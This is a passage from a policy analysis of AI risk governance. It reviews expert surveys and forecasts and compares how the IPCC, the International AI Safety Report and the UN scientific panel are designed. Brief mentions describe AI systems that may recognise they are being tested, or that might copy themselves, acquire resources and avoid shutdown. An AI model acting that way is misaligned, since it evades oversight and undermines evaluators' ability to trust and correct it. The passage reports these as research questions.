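The participants came from universities, companies, governments and civil society in 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Some answered direct invitations, some were referred by colleagues, and others volunteered.

People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than those who ignore it. The participants also rated only the risks they knew best, so each average comes from 34 to 163 people, who may have chosen their field because its risks worried them. They were also risk specialists with no record of accurate prediction, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have proved unusually accurate in forecasting contests.

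A government therefore has decent grounds to distrust the 21.5% figure, but to justify waiting, it would have to think the figure wrong by a large factor. Even if mitigations had a fifth of the effect on dangerous capabilities that the experts implied, a cut of 2 percentage points would still be worth $20 billion against a loss of $1 trillion.

#### Where they agreed

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to name the three risks that concerned them most. Only 26.8% named weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). If the experts had chosen three of the 24 risks at random, 12.5% would have named each one, so the most common choice was named only about twice as often as chance would predict. Since a diagnosis that names one leading danger would leave out the main worries of most of the panel,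 the parties are more likely to accept one that lists several dangers with a probability for each.

The experts agreed more about who would suffer and who should act. They judged users and the affected public the most vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility to general-purpose AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. As with the company in the act-now example, those best placed to prevent the harm would not bear most of it.

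Experts agreed most at the extremes of the scale. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if more than 60% of the experts chose the median score and at least 90% came within one point of it. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", against 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The difference is partly real, because it is easier to see that the public would suffer from disinformation than to say how exposed a hotel chain is to it. It is also partly arithmetic. The median can reach the top of a five-point scale only if at least half the experts choose the top score, which is already close to the 60% threshold. A median in the middle can come from scores spread across the whole scale.

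On severity the pattern was the reverse. Most experts' expected level of harm was around "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. That is unfortunate for negotiators, because the decision whether to act now depends mostly on that probability.

Saeri and colleagues think that more evidence could resolve much of the dispute about vulnerability, since who is exposed to a risk is a question of fact. They think the dispute about responsibility is largely about values. For example, whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers' AI agents do depends on how one thinks blame should be divided along a supply chain.

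### What opposing experts argue about

People who argue about AI in public seem to share more values than their tone suggests. Koçak and colleagues (first posted December 2025, revised September 2026) studied guests' remarks on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026. They used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and impacts, along with the stated and unstated premises behind each. Then they paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic and looked for where they could not both be right. They separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were resolved.

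On whether AI could destroy humanity, 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. On jobs, 48% were about forecasts, 38% about causes and only 7% about values.

One of their pairs is the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks developers can manage catastrophic risks as they go, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether anybody could recover from a serious failure. A convincing account of how AI systems fail might bring them closer, though better ethical arguments would not.

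By contrast, about a third of the disagreements about AI companions were over values, such as whether comfort from a machine can be as good as comfort from a person. The sample was small, though, and the higher share of value disputes was not statistically significant. Only about a quarter of the opposing pairs contradicted each other at all, compared with 82% on human extinction. So before trying to reconcile two camps, a convener should check that they are answering the same question.

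Koçak and colleagues studied podcast guests, who are better known and more talkative than most delegates and do not have to vote on anything. Their method also cannot detect a motive that a speaker conceals. They warn that disputes about forecasts and causes could turn into disputes about identity and values, which evidence can no longer resolve. If they are right, research is most useful early, before the parties have campaigned on their positions.

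For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) invited 1,090 experts to take a survey, and 111 answered, most of them academics who work on machine learning. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that operators could switch off a system that misbehaved, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. The other group saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives to preserve itself.

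The groups disagreed most about whether we can always turn AIs off and whether people overstate catastrophic risks. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.3 on the claim that "we can always just turn off our AIs", while academics averaged 2.9 and people in industry 2.7. On the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks, the averages were 1.6, 3.3 and 3.6 respectively. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% called those risks overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A convener could use the same survey to report broad consensus or a deep split, depending on which question they cited.

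Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about the theory of AI safety. Of those asked, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. Field concludes that advocates should begin by explaining the concepts. That may help, but the survey does not show that learning about them makes people worry, since people who already worry may read more about safety. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme where Field was working.

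### How far discussion moves people

If ignorance were the main problem, a long and well-run discussion between opponents should fix it. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) describes a project in which 22 superforecasters and domain experts tried such a discussion over about two months in the spring of 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The "concerned" participants put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

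The participants read each other's arguments, discussed them at length and looked for "cruxes", meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about 1 point.

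The two groups' median estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms: 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Much of the original gap was therefore about how soon and how suddenly the harm would come. This is encouraging for negotiators, because parties who expect similar dangers at different speeds can at least agree on what to watch for.

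A good measurement can settle a forecast of what AI will be able to do and still leave people disagreeing about what the effects would be. In a pilot survey with the same institute, METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what would follow from various hypothetical results about AI's ability to do AI research. It reported that significant disagreement remained about how to interpret such measurements. Some people expect that automating AI research would transform the economy, and others expect bottlenecks elsewhere to slow that change.

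Forecasters do sometimes change their estimates. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic pushed back their expected dates for AGI during 2025, and in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again. All three publish their forecasts and expect to revise them. Revising is harder for delegates who have defended an estimate in public, which is one argument for collecting estimates anonymously, as the Delphi study did.

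### When people expect powerful AI

The best current figures on timing come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May of that year. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI, as the institute defines it, exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts were very uncertain about the date, giving a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

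The panel also showed how far views moved as time passed and evidence accumulated. In the summer of 2025, participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Nine months later, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This roughly halved the gap between the two groups without an organized debate. About three quarters of those who answered both times stayed within one point of their first answer.

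Experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. While the survey was still open, METR published a result close to that, 3 hours and 6 minutes, for Anthropic's Mythos model. In an earlier tournament, the institute found that participants had underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, superforecasters most of all. A party that relies on expert forecasts to justify waiting should consider that recent forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress.

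Anthropic's staff expect AI to advance much faster than US adults do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. The company surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees in August, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Working adults expected AI to be able to do an average of 28% of their own work by 2030, while staff expected 75%.

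This is compatible with the 2050 median because the questions differ. Making one great discovery requires much less than beating strong professionals in every office occupation, so somebody could consistently expect the first in 2029 and the second in 2050.

The Anthropic survey also shows how to locate a disagreement. Staff and public largely agreed about what AI can do today. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups seem to differ in their experience of what AI can do rather than in their theories of the labour market. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of staff. The researchers also put people's answers into a model of the economy. According to the Korean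 summary, the median US growth rate for 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff, and beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap. Researchers could test those beliefs now by timing people at work with and without AI, whereas the growth forecasts can't be checked until 2030.

Until then, other parties have to decide how much weight to give the staff's views. The staff see models before release and use AI heavily at work, so they may know something others don't. But they also work for a company whose value depends on rapid progress, and people who expect little from AI are unlikely to join it. Both knowledge and bias may shape their answers, and the survey cannot separate the two.

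The public's fears differ from the specialists' too. The Delphi panel was most concerned about weapons and cyberattacks. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 64% feared job losses and 56% feared that people would come to depend on AI for thinking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes wide gaps between experts and the public on employment, the economy and health care. A diagnosis that covers only the specialists' concerns may be accurate and still lose the support of voters who worry about their jobs.

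### What each group asked the UN for

The ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that in the UN's consultation before the Global Dialogue, only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. This seems to show another split over risk, but the way the UN asked the question does not support the conclusion that governments take the risks less seriously.

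Respondents could select up to four of seven themes for urgent action, as the OECD's reply (2026) shows. They did not have to estimate probabilities or say which theme mattered most. The UN's ranking presumably reflects how many respondents in each group selected each theme. A government could select both safety and capacity-building, and a few respondents leaving out one of them could change their group's ranking.

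The labels also meant different things to different people. CCIA (2026), an association of technology companies, ticked safety, capacity-building, the social and economic implications of AI, and interoperability, which means making different countries' rules work together. It left the boxes for human rights, for transparency and oversight, and for open-source AI empty, but in its explanation it treated human rights and transparency as part of AI safety. Anyone who only counts the ticks will wrongly conclude that CCIA ignored those two subjects.

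Civil society groups also had different priorities. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum asks the UN to recognise "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations under which rich countries that did more to cause a problem also do more to solve it. The forum wants redress for the costs the digital economy has imposed on the global South. This demand is partly about values and partly about who should pay, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive has almost no bearing on it.

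According to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026), more than half of the written submissions to the consultation came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. This makes the consultation a useful corrective to the Delphi panel, which was mostly European and North American. But the respondents chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of world opinion.

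Aneja and Gupta also question the priority that governments gave to capacity-building. They argue that the UN treats access to AI as desirable in itself and neglects to ask who profits when a risky technology spreads. A government with few computers and engineers might reply that it can't regulate systems it can't examine. Evidence could help resolve part of this disagreement, for example by showing whether earlier programmes left countries better able to regulate, but the rest depends on what each country wants from AI.

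The groups may agree about the risks more than their rankings imply. Participants at the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw views converging across forums on common issues, including lost jobs, biological threats, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks, and credited this partly to the major scientific reports. If that is right, the split over capacity-building is mainly about priorities, and parties with different priorities can often trade. A government that wants engineers and computing power could accept common testing rules in return for help with both, and would then have people who can run the tests.

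## Setting up a scientific panel that all sides accept

Better evidence can narrow some disputes about AI risk, but only if the parties trust whoever assembles it. Campaigners will doubt a risk assessment by an AI company, and Chinese officials will doubt one from an American government laboratory. Governments have therefore turned to scientific panels, groups of experts who assess published evidence but don't decide policy.

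The best-known panel of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations founded in 1988 and which has completed six rounds of assessment. AI has two such bodies. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 asked for what became the International AI Safety Report, now in its second edition. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and the panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

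Governments tend to ignore findings they did not help shape, but everyone else distrusts findings that governments could alter. Tony Oweke describes this dilemma in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Oweke had represented one side in the argument, negotiating on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

### Who appoints the experts

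At the IPCC, governments and other organisations nominate authors. A bureau of experts elected by the governments then chooses among the nominees based on expertise and a balance of regions, sexes, institutions and disciplines. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) recommends that AI researchers learn from this process.

The Safety Report gives governments less say. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it, and other governments nominate advisory panel members, who comment on drafts but do not write them.

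Countries argued for a long time over the UN panel's design. A first draft of the resolution, in March 2025, proposed two tiers, with 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and an advisory committee of 40 people elected by the General Assembly. In the negotiations, by Oweke's account, developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and a way to guide the panel's administration. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Both positions are understandable. A country with no AI laboratories has few other ways to direct researchers towards its problems, but governments that wanted to suppress a finding could use the same channel.

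The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set out the compromise, a single panel of 40 people serving in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends members and the General Assembly appoints them, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations. One co-chair must come from a developing country and one from a developed country. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.

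The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries, said they had shown "considerable flexibility", while Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, stressed scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Oweke says governments could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they adopted a vague text without specifying who would write the panel's rules of procedure.

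More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call that autumn, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the applicants, and in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 people the Secretary-General had chosen, 19 women and 21 men. Their terms run to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

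The United States, which voted against the panel, complained of the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen its members, the Inquirer reported. The complaint has some merit, because the UN published its criteria but did not explain in its account of the selection why it chose these 40 people from about 65 candidates per seat. Ukraine supported the panel but worried about a conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

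### Who sets the questions

Governments approve the outline of each IPCC report before writing begins. This makes it harder for them to call the report irrelevant later, but it also lets them keep a subject out of it.

Bengio's team has more freedom and used it to narrow the second Safety Report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, partly because the UN panel would deal with broader concerns. That avoids duplication, but a government whose voters care most about discrimination will find little in the report to show them.

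The General Assembly asked the UN panel to cover the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, except for military uses. The panel decided that this exception also covers the misuse of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military. A shared diagnosis based only on the panel's work would therefore leave out some of the dangers that governments fear most from one another.

Within those limits, the members chose their own topics. The central warning of the preliminary report is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that progress had been fast for several years, that over a billion people use conversational AI every week, and that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It also reported that:

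- Tests are becoming less informative. Models may have memorised the answers, score almost perfectly on many older tests, and may recognise that they are being tested.
- Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, so many decisions about safeguards and release take place inside firms.
- More than 7,000 languages are in use, but developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of them. One system translating into or from Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides".
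- More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from laws to company codes, and few of them come with any measurement of whether they work.

A week after the panel published its preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected to its priorities. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) ask why the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives less attention to the everyday harms of existing systems. They note that these emphases match the research interests of some prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they say that without a published method for ranking topics, readers cannot tell whether the priorities reflect considered judgment or just who happened to sit on the panel.

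The claim of thin treatment is debatable. Four of the report's eight headline findings concern the concentration of AI in few hands, unequal access to it, or the conditions poorer countries need to benefit from it, and a fifth concerns human rights. The complaint about method is stronger. The panel said it had focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks but did not explain how it had picked them. This matters to negotiators because governments that put capacity-building first and companies that put safety first can each suspect the other of shaping the agenda.

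### Who approves the text

The IPCC's authors write chapters that total thousands of pages, and experts and governments comment on successive drafts. The authors then condense the chapters into a summary for policymakers of a few dozen pages. Government delegates meet the authors for about a week, often working overnight, to go through the summary line by line. A sentence stays only if no government still objects. The authors can refuse any wording that the chapters don't support, and governments "accept" the chapters as a whole without rewriting them. In practice, a government can soften or delete a sentence in the summary but can't insert a finding that the scientists reject.

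When governments must approve a scientific panel's summary, they can delete a great deal of it. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change worked on a summary passage about international climate agreements. The economist Robert Stavins, one of the scientists responsible for the passage, wrote afterwards that governments would approve it only once it contained nothing uncomfortable for any of them, and that almost three quarters of it had been cut. The deleted material remained in the full chapter, which far fewer people read.

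In return, every government has taken part in approving every line of the summary, so disputing the science later is awkward, though still possible. Governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, but two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

Neither AI body gives governments this power. For the Safety Report, the writers consider comments from the governments' nominees, from senior researchers, and from companies and civil society groups, and use them "where appropriate". Bengio has ultimate responsibility. Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments could filter the UN panel's findings, but on formal approval the United Nations has been explicit: the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The General Assembly can question the co-chairs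 up to twice a year but cannot edit their report. (The expert panels on the ozone layer also publish without line-by-line approval.)

Governments still have one indirect way to influence the UN panel. The General Assembly can decide in a 2027 review whether the panel's terms of reference should continue, so members know that an unwelcome report could put the panel's future at risk.

#### What it means to back the Safety Report

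Because no government approves the Safety Report, "backing" it means less than news coverage has sometimes implied. The second edition lists an advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The countries are:

- Africa: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.
- The Americas: Brazil, Canada, Chile and Mexico.
- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea.
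- Europe: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.
- The Middle East: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

The United States, Russia, Iran and most of the world's poorer countries are missing from the panel. China's presence is valuable, but it shows only that China nominated an adviser. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* says that panel members will share and promote the findings in their own countries. Bengio and colleagues state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported its development. Only Britain and India went further, each contributing a foreword by a minister. A negotiator could fairly quote the report to the Chinese delegation as work in which China's nominee took part, but not as something China had agreed to.

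#### A design between the two

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a middle course while the UN was still negotiating. Experts would write the annual report, and a council of 40 member states would approve it by a two-thirds majority. Any state could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the experts' wording would also require a two-thirds majority.

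If all 40 states voted, changing a sentence or approving the report would take 27 votes. Unlike at the IPCC, a single government could not water down a sentence, and 14 governments could protect a sentence that the other 26 disliked. But the same 14 could also block the whole report. It would be safer to publish the experts' text, with the footnotes, on a fixed date whether or not the council approved it.

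#### Advice without recommendations

The UN panel's mandate, like the IPCC's, is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and Bengio's team follows the same rule in the Safety Report. This lets governments with opposing policies accept the same findings and protects the experts from accusations of lobbying.

Keeping scientific findings separate from policy recommendations is hard. The preliminary report calls platforms for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical", and a platform based at the UN "one promising option". This wording is mild, but it comes close to a recommendation, and it favours the UN, which created the panel.

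Wording that seems neutral can carry a political judgment too. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares the panel's definition of AI with earlier ones, such as the OECD's 2019 definition of AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The UN panel described machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and left out who designs them and for what purpose. Salvaggio fears that countries without their own AI researchers will copy this language into policies that overlook developers' responsibility.

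The panel's report does say in one bullet point that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm. Salvaggio welcomes that line but argues that much of the rest undermines it. Anyone drafting legal duties would do better to take the definition from another source.

### Showing doubt and dissent

Two scientists can agree that something is "likely" while one means 60% and the other 95%. The IPCC's authors avoid this by using fixed terms for probabilities:

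| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A second scale, from very low to very high confidence, shows how far to trust a finding. Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how well different lines of evidence agree. A claim based on a dozen studies can still be rated low confidence if the studies contradict each other. Authors normally give a probability only when their confidence is high enough to justify one.

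Readers can misunderstand the IPCC's terms for probability. In experiments published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers took "very likely" to mean well below 90%, even with the IPCC's definitions available. Printing the numbers beside the words brought readers' interpretations closer to those definitions.

#### The missing ice

In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, excluding any future rapid change in the flow of ice sheets. Satellites had already shown glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speeding up, but the models of the time could not reproduce this, and the scientists writing the report did not agree on how to estimate it.

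The report stated the omission in the heading above the figures, warned that it could not rule out larger rises, and mentioned that faster ice flow might add 10 to 20 centimetres to the upper end. It gave no upper bound. But people repeat figures more readily than warnings. The top of the range in the 2001 report had been 88 centimetres, so anyone who compared only the figures would have thought the danger had shrunk, when the two reports had handled uncertainty differently.

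In *The Limits of Consensus*, published that year, Michael Oppenheimer and three other climate researchers argued that a panel looking for common ground reports the outcomes its members can agree on, and those figures then become fixed in policymakers' minds. The panel leaves out extreme possibilities because its experts disagree about them, even though those possibilities may matter most to a decision.

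The IPCC later changed its practice. In 2021 it gave likely ranges for sea-level rise by 2100, which reached about one metre under very high emissions. It added separately that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres, because scientists understood ice sheets poorly.

Suppose that 30 of an AI panel's 40 members put the chance of a $1,000 billion catastrophe at 1%, while the other ten put it at 20%. Governments are considering a measure that costs $10 billion and would halve the risk. The measure is worth $5 billion by the majority's estimate and $100 billion by the minority's, so governments should reject it if the majority is right. If the panel reports only what most members accept, governments will see "about 1%" and never learn that a quarter of the experts thought rejection a terrible mistake. Averaging the members' answers gives 5.75%, which makes the measure worth almost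 $29 billion, but governments that see only the average won't learn that no member believes it.

#### What the AI reports did

Bengio and colleagues dealt with uncertainty about AI's future partly by including four OECD scenarios for progress to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Scenarios let people who disagree endorse the same report, though a government still has to decide which one to prepare for.

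The UN panel took less trouble to show where its members differed. The preliminary report represents "a broad consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's job includes recording disagreement, which is only natural among 40 experts from different fields and regions. They want the panel to say what level of support counts as consensus, to print competing positions with the reasons for each, and to use calibrated terms like the IPCC's. (They also misquote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would be a more startling admission.)

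The panel was more candid about conflicting evidence and gaps in knowledge than its critics allow. It cited a study finding that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by roughly 15%, relative to others, in the occupations most exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect. It also listed seven areas in which it could not draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs and the actual risk of engineered pandemics. But disagreement between members is a separate matter, and a delegate still cannot tell from the disclaimer whether two members or fifteen dissented from the warning about loss of control.

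The panel could fix this with little effort by having members answer a short list of questions anonymously, as the experts in the Delphi study did, and publishing the spread of answers. The IPCC also publishes reviewers' comments along with the authors' replies, so outsiders can see which objections the authors rejected and why.

### How often the panel reports

An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, which leaves time for extensive review. Reviewers sent in more than 78,000 comments on the 2021 volume about the physical science. Errors still get through. The 2007 assessment included a claim, taken from a campaign group's report, that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim was badly wrong, and the IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010. The resulting controversy helped bring about an outside review of its procedures.

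An AI panel could not wait six years between reports. Even at the slower of the doubling rates that the UN panel cited, the length of the software tasks AI can complete would grow more than a thousandfold in that time.

A yearly report also goes out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December, wrote that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In May, METR's figure for Mythos was just over three hours. The two figures may not use the same standard, but a negotiator who quoted the first in June would have been using a badly outdated figure. Bengio's team had already felt the need to publish two short updates between the report's first and second editions.

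The UN panel reports every year and may issue briefs on single topics in between. Its members first met on 3 March 2026 and published their report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They called the report preliminary and left wider consultation with outside experts for later. The short schedule is the best answer to several of the criticisms. The General Assembly had tied the report to a meeting in July, so a panel with no rules of procedure had about three months to reach agreement. Waiting to document every deliberation would have left governments at the first Global Dialogue without a report.

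Haste excuses some of the panel's omissions, but not its failure to publish members' financial interests or explain how it chose its topics, since each takes only days. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report is due before the second Dialogue in May 2027. By then the panel will have had a year to do both.

A panel could issue short updates on measurements every few months, marked as lightly reviewed, and keep its slower procedure for judgments about causes and probabilities. Oweke warns that the UN panel's briefs will receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual report, so it would help if the panel labelled the difference clearly.

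### Who pays and who runs the office

Scientists write IPCC reports without pay, and governments fund the organisation's meetings and small staff through voluntary contributions. When the United States stopped paying in 2017, other governments gave more. The IPCC survived because it had many possible donors and didn't depend on any one of them.

The Safety Report depends much more on one government. Britain commissioned it and provides much of its secretariat from the UK AI Security Institute, with help from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. According to the UK government (2025), Britain agreed to continue until the participating countries find the report a long-term international home. This dependence is a weakness even if British officials never edit the findings, because the government could close the secretariat if its priorities changed.

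The General Assembly gave the UN panel no new money. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and encouraged donors to contribute. Contributions came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation built on a technology fortune. The panel's secretariat says it could not have done its work without its donors. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel named its donors without saying how much they gave or on what conditions. They also find it awkward that a body warning about the concentration of AI in rich countries relies on money from three rich governments and a technology fortune.

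They propose a pooled fund, so that nobody can link one donor's money to one finding. That would help, but the fund still needs contributors. Until it has them, the panel could publish each contribution and its terms, as the Assembly seems to have intended when it asked for donations to be "made public in the interest of full transparency".

The choice of secretariat may matter more than the money. According to Oweke, governments wanted UN staff to handle only administration and logistics, because UN agencies compete for AI mandates and might steer the panel towards their own interests. They were also unwilling to put the secretariat in the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but that office now coordinates it. Nine officials from various UN bodies served as rapporteurs for the preliminary report.

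The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the three staff members who helped with drafting answered to the panel on content. There is no evidence that officials shaped the findings. But the office has its own policy role, so a government that dislikes the sentence about a UN-based platform will readily suspect it came from the office. Tucker and colleagues recommend a firewall between the scientific work and the office.

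### Conflicts of interest

Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The limit of two members per employer prevents any one company from dominating, but it does not cap the industry's total share.

Morse and colleagues proposed keeping people with current ties to industry or government off the central expert committee, but allowing up to three people with industry ties in each working group. Many of the people who know the most capable systems work for the companies that build them, and a panel without them may misjudge what it reads. The proposal lets the panel draw on their knowledge without giving them the final say.

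Members of the UN panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and throughout their terms. As UN experts, they have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. However, the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, and Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of individual members' interests in the report. The promise also does not cover conflicts of interest that involve no instructions, such as owning shares in an AI company.

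Other bodies handle experts' interests in different ways. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations of interests, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy after the 2010 review. A committee examines individual forms, which are kept confidential. The European Union requires public declarations from the 60 experts who advise it on general-purpose AI, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

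Publication suits AI better than the IPCC's confidential approach, because AI companies employ so many of the leading researchers and fund so many others. It is also only a start. Someone has to decide when a member should stay out of a discussion, which is why Tucker and colleagues ask for a standing committee and rules on recusal. (Virginia Dignum, one of the five, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so this is not criticism from an opponent of the idea.)

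Disclosure forms also miss the overlap between the UN panel and the Safety Report, which is a subtler problem. Bengio leads both, two more members of the panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the panel cites the Safety Report as a source. This overlap is natural in a small field and does not make either report wrong, but a sceptical government can reasonably count their agreement as less than two independent opinions. Bommasani, who also helped to write the second Safety Report, argues that its strength is gathering evidence and that the field still lacks a proper way to form a scientific consensus.

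#### Whose evidence counts

Finally, Tucker and colleagues object that the panel criticised developers for testing their own systems but then relied on evidence from developers and people close to them. Their examples are benchmark scores and the doubling time of AI tasks.

The doubling time comes from METR and the panel's benchmark data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that is not a frontier developer, so these are not the best examples of the panel relying on companies' evidence. Elsewhere the panel cited companies' own publications, including Anthropic's reports about its Mythos model. It had little choice, since outsiders often cannot examine a closed model except on terms the developer sets, and leaving out the companies' evidence would have meant ignoring much of what is known about the newest systems.

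A panel can use evidence from AI companies and still warn its readers about the source. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside references from AI companies, so readers can see when a claim relies on a developer's own account. The UN panel could adopt the same mark in its next report. Wherever an important finding depends on company data, it could also add a sentence saying whether anyone outside the company has been able to check it.

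## Getting evidence that only the companies hold

A scientific panel can flag findings that depend on company data, but it cannot cite evidence that companies don't share. AI developers use models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. They keep many of their test results private and are usually the first to know when a system misbehaves. Only they can measure how much AI is speeding up their own research, and faster research leaves everyone else less time to prepare.

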